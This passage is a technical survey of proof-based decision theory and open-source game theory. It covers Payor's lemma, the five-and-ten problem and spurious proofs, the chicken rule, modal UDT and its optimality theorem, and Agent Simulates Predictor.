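James Payor found a lemma that leads to cooperation more directly. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) states it for a group of any size, with x standing for "everyone in the group cooperates".

**Payor's lemma.** If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
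3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifiably cooperates, then it cooperates. Suppose each member's rule is to cooperate if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Then the lemma's assumption holds, and everyone cooperates. But if one member is DefectBot, x is false, and □x → x amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. PA doesn't prove that, so the other members defect.

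In PA, anything provable with the lemma is also provable with Löb's theorem, since line 4 is already the assumption of Löb's theorem. The lemma's advantage is that it needs neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, the condition that a system can prove that its proofs are checkable. The bounded form of D3 took up most of the Lean code. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the resulting proofs of cooperation are about three times as efficient as those that use Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives five related designs. The reference page *Payor's Lemma* mentions the hope that the lemma, unlike Löb's theorem, might have a version for probabilities, but leaves open whether this will work.

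Even with the lemma, however, FairBot still needs Löb's theorem. For two FairBots, □x → x is provable from their code, so the lemma's assumption is just as hard to prove as x. A designer who wants to use Payor's lemma instead has to give the agents a different rule.

A more radical alternative is to do without proofs and run the opponent's code after all. This avoids the infinite regress if each program sometimes cooperates without running its opponent. Suppose a program does this with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until some copy cooperates outright, after 20 levels on average. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the top, so both programs cooperate. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates one time in twenty, so it is slightly exploitable, but DefectBot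 gets only 0.15 on average, far less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the Löbian approach, and that Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have worked out which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach. Simulation doesn't require assuming that a proof system is sound or limiting the length of proofs about proofs. But a simulator has to wait for its opponent to finish. If the opponent is a FairBot<sub>k</sub>, the simulator must run its whole search, whereas a proof of a few lines can sometimes establish what a very long computation will do. Other models use neither proofs nor simulations. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) let each player choose numerical parameters that influence both players' behaviour, and find that selfish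 learning starts to favour cooperation once this influence is strong enough.

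## The five-and-ten problem: an agent misled by a proof about itself

FairBot plays only one game, and its designer decided in advance that it should cooperate if it finds a proof of cooperation. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev described a more general agent that works out for itself which action is best in whatever situation it faces. Researchers then found that the Löbian argument behind FairBot's cooperation can also make a utility-maximising agent take five dollars when it could have taken ten.

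### Slepnev's agent

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) models the world as a deterministic program, world(), that returns a number, the utility. world() calls another deterministic program, agent(), which returns an action. agent() can read the source code of both programs, so the only things it doesn't know are consequences of the code that it hasn't worked out yet. Its task is to make world() return the highest number possible.

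*Controlling Constant Programs* points out that this is an unusual kind of control. A control problem normally comes with a variable to set and a function from that variable to the outcome. Here, world() takes no input and returns a fixed number, so the agent has to infer from the code how that number depends on its action.

The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". When the search ends, it takes the action for which it found the largest u.

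Newcomb's problem shows how this works. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Written as a program, world() calls agent() once to fill the closed box and once to pay out. Let action 1 be taking only the closed box and action 2 taking both. Two theorems follow easily from the code of world(), without any study of agent():

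- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

The agent returns 1 and gets the million without being told that the predictor runs a copy of it. If world() used a differently written program, agent2(), to make the prediction, the agent would reach the same decision as long as it could prove that agent2() and agent() return the same value. A simpler program that replaced each call to agent() with a constant and checked which constant gave the best result would not detect the connection between agent() and agent2().

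An agent that returns 1 has found only one value for action 2, even though every sentence of the form "if agent() = 2, then ..." is true. These sentences are true because the agent is deterministic and returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false, and in formal logic an if-then sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part is. But if the agent could prove two different values for action 2, they would together show that agent() ≠ 2. From that it could prove that action 2 yields any number, including two million, and it would then have returned 2. This argument assumes that the length limit leaves room for the proof of two million.

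The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice. To prove that it will return 1, it would have to prove that its search won't also find a proof that action 2 yields more. That amounts to proving that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem prevents it from doing.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs could mislead an agent of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a version with two short programs. The universe U returns 5 if the agent A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

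(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. But if the search is long enough, it takes the 5. Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0),

and let □P mean that P has a proof within the agent's search limit.

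1. ⊢ A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of the universe.
2. ⊢ A = 5 → ¬(A = 10), because the agent returns only one value.
3. ⊢ A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0), from line 2, because an if-then sentence with a false first part is true.
4. ⊢ A = 5 → P, from lines 1 and 3.
5. ⊢ □P → A = 5, from the code of the agent: if P has a proof within the limit, the agent finds it and takes the 5, since 5 is greater than 0.
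6. ⊢ □P → P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ P, by Löb's theorem.

The agent finds this proof of P and takes the 5. Line 7 uses the bounded form of Löb's theorem, which is why the search has to be long enough. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious. It is a valid proof that taking the 10 has a bad result, and it exists only because the agent doesn't take the 10 after finding it.

Both halves of P are true. The agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and "A = 10 → U = 0" is true because the agent does not take the 10. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, directly from the code of the universe. The two statements about the 10 don't contradict each other, since together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it. PA's soundness protected FairBot from exploitation, but here the agent gets five dollars less than it could have, even though every theorem it relied on is true.

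### Why a true "if" can mislead

The derivation is possible because the agent uses the if-then of formal logic to compare its options (line 3) and acts on what it proves (line 5).

When people compare options, they use a different "if", the counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened. Somebody who has just taken a five-dollar bill instead of a ten can still correctly say "if I had taken the ten, I would have ten dollars", while "if I had taken the ten, I would have nothing" is false. The logical if-then counts both as true, as it does any claim about what follows from an action the agent doesn't take.

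A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post showed that this causes trouble even without Löb's theorem. Suppose that world() returns 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and that the agent relies on a separate module to estimate how likely statements are. The module assigns 99 per cent to "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and 99 per cent to "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, so the module would score well on accuracy.

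The agent looks for a proof of P as evidence that the 5 is better, and takes the 5 if it finds one. But in this universe P is equivalent to A = 5, because line 4 shows that A = 5 implies P, and if A were 10, U would be 10 and P would be false. Any proof of P is therefore also a proof that the agent takes the 5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* illustrates the fault with a simpler rule. Someone choosing between coffee (utility 1) and death (utility −100) resolves to die if they can prove that they will die, and otherwise to have the coffee. By Löb's theorem, they can prove that they will die. Such a proof is not a good reason to die, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem follows a rule of the same form.

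Misleading implications can remain even if a designer rejects those that hold only because PA can refute their first part. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which this happens. In it, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

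PA proves A = 1 → U = 0 by the following argument. Suppose A = 1. Then the agent has found its proof, and this is verifiable in PA, so PA proves A = 1. PA therefore proves U = 10, and hence its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U = 0. PA cannot refute A = 1, because that would mean proving that a certain sentence has no proof, and hence that PA is consistent. The implication therefore passes the filter. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, even though, if PA is consistent, as nearly everybody believes, action 1 would intuitively yield 10.

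### How general is the failure?

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in designing their agent. A proof can make it take the 5, but it takes the 10 only by default. If the two bills swapped roles, the same Löbian argument would make it take the 10. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof that compares the two actions and take whichever action came out better. Its choice would then depend on its search order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct values follow almost immediately from the code of the universe.

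Slepnev's 2010 agent would also take the 10 here. It finishes its search for proofs before comparing the results, and it easily proves that taking the 10 yields ten dollars. It would take the 5 only if it had also proved that taking the 5 yields at least ten dollars. It would then receive only five dollars, making that theorem false, which is impossible if PA is sound. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours a similar rule, under which the agent takes the action with the highest provable lower bound on utility.

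*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) treats Slepnev's design as vulnerable, but describes it as finding one theorem for each action and then choosing. If the agent stops after finding one theorem about taking the 10, that theorem may be spurious.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to line 5 of the derivation, on which everything else depends. Suppose the agent stops at the first proof that favours either bill. To show that a proof of P would make it take the 5, it would have to show that no proof favouring the 10 comes earlier in the search, and it can't show this without assuming something like its own consistency. Line 5 does hold if the agent looks only for a proof of P, but that agent has been designed to take the 5 when it proves one arbitrary sentence, so it is hardly surprising that it takes the 5.

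The objection is right about the even-handed agent. However, agents that respond to proofs in only one direction are less contrived than it suggests. Fallenstein describes a "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and departs from it only on finding a proof that some other action is better. This is a reasonable design for an agent that can't hope to find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is the best. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer with the 10 as its fallback. (An agent that needs only a proof that its chosen action is good enough avoids the problem, because it never has to evaluate an action it won't take.)

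One reply to the objection is that the puzzle goes beyond any one algorithm. An agent that considers taking the 5 has to make sense of why an agent like itself, which wants money, would take the smaller bill. Still, according to the same reply, a breakdown is "not at all inevitable", and one usually has to alter an algorithm before one can test it for this failure.

### The malicious proof searcher

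Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), found a way to mislead an agent that isn't biased towards either action. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from elsewhere and checks it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Slepnev's agents are attempts to formalise it.) If the proof is valid and shows that some action a is best, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it decides for itself. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

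The agent needs a proof about what it does when it receives that same proof, but a proof can't contain a complete copy of itself. Slepnev therefore uses a program, Q, to supply the proof, which can then refer to Q's code instead. Let X be the sentence "if the agent, given Q's output, takes action 1, then U = 5, and if it takes another action, then U is at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it.

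If X has a proof, then Q finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and X is true as a result. The agent's proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

The agent checked the proof it received correctly and would have accepted a valid proof in favour of action 2 just as readily, so the bias is entirely in Q. In the discussion under the post, Vladimir Nesov identified two conditions that make Q dangerous: Q rejects natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one, and the agent acts on any valid proof Q supplies. An ordinary proof searcher differs only in accepting any proof it finds. Nesov called Q's selectiveness "motivated skepticism", and noted that Q's search succeeds because its preference for the spurious proof is enough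 to make that proof exist. *pitfalls with proofs* generalises the point, arguing that an agent is vulnerable if it is willing in general to obey proofs that it will take a given action.

An agent can be misled even if nobody deliberately builds a malicious proof searcher. Slepnev considers adding a long, complicated computation to the part of the universe's code that handles action 2, just before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best must follow the computation to its end and becomes much longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore the computation and stays about the same length. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, could then find the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant similarly note that searching for proofs in order of length works for a simple universe but may fail for an equivalent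 universe that is harder to predict.

If that long computation returned 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the better choice, and the agent might choose it because of the same spurious proof. Its success would not be evidence that it had reasoned well about the alternatives.

Slepnev's construction works by putting a biased searcher between the agent and the proofs. The commenter orthonormal asked whether one could instead leave the search alone and design a universe in which an agent that tries proofs in order of length always finds a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, proposed several such universes, but Slepnev questioned the arguments for them and gave a counterexample to a step in the proof for the last one.

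Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, gives an algorithm that predicts the behaviour of agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. He concludes that the only way to guarantee that these agents act optimally is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. So an orderly search may be enough for an agent to take the ten dollars, but it doesn't guarantee good choices in general.

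### Making the agent uncertain

Many people first suggest that a real agent is never certain what it will do. It may know its source code perfectly but not the state of its hardware, so it should give each action a nonzero probability. This solves one problem by letting the agent calculate the expected value of taking the 10. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 can't do this in the usual way, because the conditional probability of any result given that it takes the 10 is 0/0.

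But it doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can often go wrong in the usual way within that 95 per cent. They also describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that going right would mean it was insane, which would have many other bad consequences, so it goes left. Its estimate of what follows from going right may be accurate, but only because it never goes right for a good reason.

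Slepnev saw a different problem with randomness, which arises when there are copies of the agent. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem contains a random element that occasionally changes its action. If the predictor's copy of the agent uses the same random element, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copy is, which the agent was supposed to infer for itself. If the two copies use independent random elements, a random change in the agent's action doesn't affect the prediction, so the agent still has to work out by logic how its choice and the prediction are connected.

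An agent that faces similar choices repeatedly can learn from experience instead. Under epsilon-exploration, it occasionally tries each action, with a small probability ε, and sees what happens. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would eventually take the 10 and learn that it is worth ten dollars.

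But exploration shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals as a policy won't get the job. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* turns the five-and-ten problem into such a case. The agent gets a reward for taking the 10 and a much bigger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The prediction stays the same whichever bill the agent takes when it explores, so the agent learns to take the 10 and misses the bigger reward.

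### Changing what the proofs are about

Other repairs keep the proofs but stop the agent from reasoning about its own choice. In *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the agent numbers its decisions. For each action available in decision 7, for example, it considers a copy of itself that takes that action in decision 7 without deliberating but is otherwise identical. It then tries to prove which copy does best, and takes that copy's action. The copies do take the actions the agent attributes to them, so no if-then sentence about them is true merely because its first part is false. A commenter replied that this works by bringing back a Cartesian barrier, a clean separation between the agent's decision process and everything else.

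*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* offers a related repair and distinguishes two questions. An outside observer can ask which decision maximises utility, and can imagine any kind of agent making the choice. An agent that knows its own source code has to ask which decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser, and should consider only agents of that kind. A copy that takes the $5 without deliberating isn't a utility maximiser, so the repair answers only the observer's question, which is enough for the five-and-ten problem.

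One can build the same idea into the agent's language as a separate counterfactual operator. The agent then proves theorems about "the universe with an agent that does a in my place" instead of "the universe, if I do a". These proofs are short and simple because they are about programs that return a constant. The operator is very close to an intervention in causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by imagining that someone sets it from outside. It therefore loses some of the advantages of Slepnev's design, in which the agent could infer from the code where its own choice made a difference.

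In the Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code, such an agent facing PrudentBot compares a program that always cooperates with one that always defects. PrudentBot defects against both, so the agent does best by defecting. Both players then get 0, whereas two PrudentBots would get 2 each. The operator treats reliably making a choice as the same as having committed to it in advance, but PrudentBot responds differently to an opponent whose cooperation depends on PrudentBot's own.

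A more unusual proposal is to change the logic. In linear logic, an assumption is a resource that is consumed when used in a proof, just as a dollar is spent when you buy a candy bar from a vending machine. The agent begins with one token, "Start", and two rules, one that turns "Start" into five dollars and another that turns it into ten. Applying either rule uses up the token, so the agent can construct a plan for each bill but carry out only one. It chooses the plan that yields more. Further rules connect the action to the agent's source code, so after taking the ten dollars, the agent can conclude that its program returns "ten".

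The drawback is that the agent cannot use the fact that the program is its own until it has acted. If it could, it might work out which action it would take and then take the other one, which would be a contradiction. The construction also fails if the program has to return an answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run it to the end and learn its own action in advance.

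It is also doubtful that linear logic is what removes the spurious proofs. If such an agent somehow became certain that its program returns "five", it could derive a contradiction from taking the 10, and from the contradiction a guarantee of a million dollars, so it would take the 10. Slepnev's agent of 2010 already had this safeguard in ordinary logic, because it finished its search and took the action with the highest value it had found. The restriction on reusing assumptions also cannot apply everywhere. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to use the fact about its program's output twice, once for the prediction and once for its own choice of boxes, so the proposal treats facts about programs as ordinary statements that a proof may use any number of times.

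## Acting against any proof of one's own action

A spurious proof that the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing has a weak point. Combined with the correct result that taking the 10 yields 10, it proves that the agent won't take the 10. An agent would therefore be safe from such proofs if PA never proved, of any action, that the agent won't take it. The chicken rule achieves this by making the agent take at once any action that PA proves it won't take. (In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the agent plays against the universe.)

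Vladimir Nesov stated the rule explicitly in April 2011, as an instruction to immediately perform any action that implies an absurdity. That December, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) combined the rule with an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement has a proof.

### The halting-oracle agent

The universe U and the agent A are programs, as in Slepnev's earlier work. The agent proceeds in two steps.

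1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a some number u such that PA proves A = a → U = u, and take the action with the highest u.

If PA proves no utility for some action, the agent is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

The agent never acts on the first step if PA is sound. Suppose PA proved that the agent won't take some particular action. The agent would then take that action, or an earlier one on its list that PA had also ruled out, and PA would have proved something false. So PA doesn't rule out any action. The first step also keeps PA from proving two different utilities for the same action, because A = a → U = 5 and A = a → U = 10 together imply A ≠ a.

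In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10 from the code of U alone. It proves no other utilities for the two actions, so the agent takes the 10. The Löbian argument that misled the earlier agent worked only because a proof of the spurious sentence P would have made that agent take the 5. With the new agent, a proof of P would lead to a proof of A ≠ 10, and the agent would then take the 10, provided it checks the 10 first. By similar reasoning, the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an identical copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

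A consistent proof system isn't enough to keep the agent from acting on step 1. Slepnev first wrote that an agent acting on step 1 would show its proof system to be inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only show the system to be unsound. Suppose the agent uses PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. This theory proves that every statement has a proof in it, including the statement that the agent won't take the first action on its list. It therefore proves that the agent does take the first action, and so that it won't take the second. Going through its list, the agent finds no proof against the first action but does find one against the second, so it takes the second action regardless of its value.

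PA can't prove that the agent takes the 10. If it could, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and the agent would then take the 5. The argument that the agent does take the 10 assumes that PA is sound, which a stronger theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves. An observer who reasons in ZFC can therefore predict the agent's choice, but the agent can't, because it reasons in PA.

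### What the oracle does, and versions without it

A halting oracle determines whether any given program eventually stops. Slepnev's agent uses it only on programs that search all PA proofs for a proof of a particular statement, so the oracle is in effect a provability oracle. Without it, the agent would search forever before reaching step 2, as the original FairBot would before defecting.

The oracle only has to answer questions about proof searches, which are ordinary programs that don't call it. This addresses one reader's doubt that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call it. A and U appear only in the statements that the searches look for. Proofs in PA about A and U need to assume only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

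Slepnev's 2010 agent had a maximum proof length, which he now regarded as a magic constant because nothing in the code of the universe determines what it should be. With the oracle, he could define the optimal action as the one PA proves best, if there is one.

*A model of UDT without proof limits*, also by Slepnev, describes an agent that doesn't need the oracle. The agent searches until it has proved at least one utility for each action, and records the length L of the longest proof it used. It then looks for proofs that it won't take some action, up to a much greater length such as 10<sup>L</sup>, and takes the action if it finds one. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest utility. If one of the utilities was spurious, a longer proof can combine it with the correct one to show that the agent won't take that action. The second search is meant to be long enough to find this proof,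 and the agent would then take the action, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore can't have produced the spurious utility.

Nisan, another contributor to the forum LessWrong, replaced the programs with formulas of arithmetic. Nisan's agent is a formula with two inputs, the Gödel number of a formula describing the world and a number identifying which player the agent is. If PA proves that the agent will make one of its two choices, the agent makes the other. If PA proves neither, the agent makes the first choice if PA proves that choice optimal, and otherwise the second. Such a formula exists by the diagonal lemma. The formula doesn't have to be run, so it needs no oracle, but in general no computer could work out its value.

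Nisan's version also assumes only that PA+1 is consistent, which is weaker than assuming soundness. If PA ruled out the first choice the agent checks, PA would be inconsistent, and if PA ruled out the second, PA+1 would be inconsistent. Under this assumption, Nisan proved that the agent takes the better option in a simple choice and cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of how the choices are labeled.

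### Modal UDT

One can also write such agents in the provability logic GL. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, begins with somebody who asks the agent whether it would like some chocolate. Let A be the sentence that the agent says yes, and U the sentence that it gets chocolate. The offer is U ↔ A. The agent's rule is

A ↔ □(A → U),

so it says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. A → U follows from the offer, so PA proves it, and A and U are both true. Now suppose that only those who say no get chocolate, so that U ↔ ¬A. The agent's rule then reduces to A ↔ □¬A. If A were true, PA would have proved the false sentence ¬A. So A is false, and the agent declines the chocolate and gets it. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes this as the simplest setting in which an action can control an outcome by logic alone.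 Neither sentence has a free variable for the other to fill in, and U depends on A only through the way the two definitions refer to each other.

Modal UDT extends the rule to any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn and takes the first one that PA proves will lead to that outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn an algorithm like this into a modal formula. One can then calculate the agent's action along the same chain of worlds as for FairBot. No such general method exists for programs that search for proofs.

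The chicken rule no longer appears, but the agent still behaves much as if it followed the rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to every outcome, including the best. The agent would then take that action, or another that provably leads to the best outcome, as soon as it looked for a way to get that outcome. If PA is sound, the agent gets the outcome stated in any proof it acts on.

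### Fairness and the optimality theorem

Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does as well as possible on a large class of problems, given the right axioms. The problems have to be fair, meaning that an agent's outcome depends only on what it does and not on how it came to do it. Without this condition, a universe could reward only programs whose code begins with a particular line, and good reasoning wouldn't help the others. Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome.

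**Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional decision problem in provability logic, there is a true sentence such that modal UDT, using PA with that sentence as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get on the problem.

The proof uses an extra axiom that lists every action with its outcome. Such a list exists because each action in a provably extensional problem has one true outcome. With this axiom, the agent's proof system proves that some action leads to the best attainable outcome, and the agent finds this proof when its search reaches that outcome. It can't have stopped earlier, at a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome. If it had, it would have taken that action and, because the system is sound, got an outcome that no agent can get.

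An axiom that lists the outcomes nearly gives the agent the answer. Later work made the theorem less trivial by showing that the axiom doesn't have to describe the problem at all. PA+n is enough for some n, because adding enough consistency axioms to PA settles every statement of the relevant kind. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes there and what outcome the rival gets.

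However, no single n works for every fair problem. For any modal decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem that gives an agent the second-best outcome if it takes the action T would take on this same problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action. The problem is fair in Fallenstein's sense, because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. T gets the second-best outcome, while a program hard-coded to take a different action gets the best. So no one agent is optimal on every fair problem, which is why the theorem lets the axioms vary with the problem. Modal UDT with a large enough n gets the best outcome on T's evil problem, but there is another evil problem on which that version of modal UDT gets only the second-best.

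T hasn't obviously made a mistake. T's rival succeeds because it has the answer to a computation slightly too hard for T, and T could do equally well if somebody told it what the rival had decided. In a sense, T also had no better option, because if it had chosen differently, the evil problem would have computed that choice too, and T would still have got the second-best outcome.

### Worlds where PA is inconsistent

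Since PA never proves that the agent won't take a given action, every action has some model of PA in which the agent takes it. One can therefore think of the agent as judging each action by the models in which it takes that action, where the action leads to utility u if U = u in all of them. These models include the ordinary natural numbers only for the action the agent actually takes, so for any other action they are all nonstandard.

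Every real proof also exists in a nonstandard model, so the halting-oracle agent still finds the utilities from step 2 there. A pseudo-proof might add a second utility for some action, but two utilities for one action amount to a proof that the agent won't take it, and the agent would then act on step 1. So if the agent takes the 5 in a nonstandard model, it does so because the model contains a pseudo-proof that it won't. In such a model PA is inconsistent, or at least PA+1 is. The agent is therefore evaluating the 5 by what would happen if arithmetic were inconsistent and it were playing chicken in step 1.

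This does no harm in the ordinary five-and-ten problem, because the code of U gives each bill its proper value in every model. Fallenstein found a variant where it does harm. Taking the 5 still yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, the exception never applies to an agent that takes the 10, so a program that simply takes the 10 gets ten dollars, but modal UDT takes the 5. The table traces modal UDT along the chain of worlds, assuming that it checks the 10 first.

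| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "PA proves that the agent won't take the 10" | true | false | false |
| Bill taken | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Dollars received | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At world 0, every statement counts as provable, including the statement that taking the 10 yields ten dollars, so the agent takes the 10. The exception also applies there, so the agent gets nothing. It doesn't take the 10 at any other world. PA therefore proves A = 10 → U = 0, and the agent takes the 5.

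The optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem, which isn't provably extensional. The payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. A version of modal UDT that uses PA+1 takes the 10 and gets the ten dollars, although one can defeat that version as well by making the exception refer to PA+1. Fallenstein's more serious worry was that the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Consider instead a universe that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it isn't. There PA proves nothing useful about either action, so it is at least clear that the agent is guessing. In the five-and-ten variant, PA proves exactly one utility for each action, which is just what the chicken rule was supposed to provide. (The Troll Bridge problem exploits the same weakness.)

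A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* at first hoped that the rule would give a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, since it guarantees a consistent theory of what follows from each action. The commenter then concluded that the construction was less interesting, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program too obscure for PA to predict would give much the same result. That replacement requires finding every instance of the agent in the universe, and anyone who can do that has already solved the original problem of how the universe depends on the agent.

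### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also run into difficulty when it can prove too much about others. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor did, so it treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty.

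*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise by giving the two sides different strengths. One side uses ZFC but can only search proofs up to some length, while the other uses the weaker axioms of PA but can search all its proofs. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and PA can trace any computation that finishes within a known time. ZFC therefore proves that a program with such a time limit returns a given value if and only if PA proves that it does.

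Suppose first that the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor in PA. The predictor fills the closed box if PA proves that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds. ZFC proves that the predictor will be right about the agent. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000, and no proof of anything better. It takes only the closed box and gets the $1,000,000.

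With the proof systems exchanged, the agent can search all PA proofs and the predictor can search ZFC proofs up to a length limit. The predictor can reason as follows.

1. If the closed box is full, PA proves that it is, by tracing the predictor's own search. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
2. If the closed box is empty, PA proves that too. The best result it can prove is then $1,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent takes both.
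3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.

The argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. In the first case, an agent with a limited search got $1,000,000.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's to get the same results without length limits, which shows that the limits aren't responsible for them. The side with ZFC has a halting oracle. The other side can search all proofs that use PA plus every true statement of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check whether any given number has F.

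A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggests that taking both boxes may even be right here, because the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. The commenter still worries that PA proves that taking only the closed box yields $0, but doesn't prove that it yields a million. Others doubt that the story makes sense. An agent with much more computing power than its predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so one has to explain why the agent should expect the predictor to be accurate.

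Greater computing power can hurt an agent in bargaining too. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game that Slepnev devised in 2011, in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. A human who knows this can write 9, and the agent will predict this and do best by writing 1.

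### Attempts to make the stronger agent win

Many proposed remedies have the agent decide before it has worked out what the predictor did. In a related problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. The halting-oracle agent solves this if N is large enough. It leaves the long searches to the oracle, which answers instantly, so the agent's running time is short. PA can therefore prove that the predictor will see it finish.

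An agent without an oracle can sometimes succeed by reasoning about its own running time. It has to find the intended proof, which shows that the predictor predicts it correctly, in far fewer than N steps. This is possible if N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. The agent fails if N is a large random number, because the predictor's code must then contain all of N's roughly log N digits, and any proof about the universe has to include that code. An exhaustive search for a proof that long takes more than N steps, by which time the predictor has stopped trying to predict the agent.

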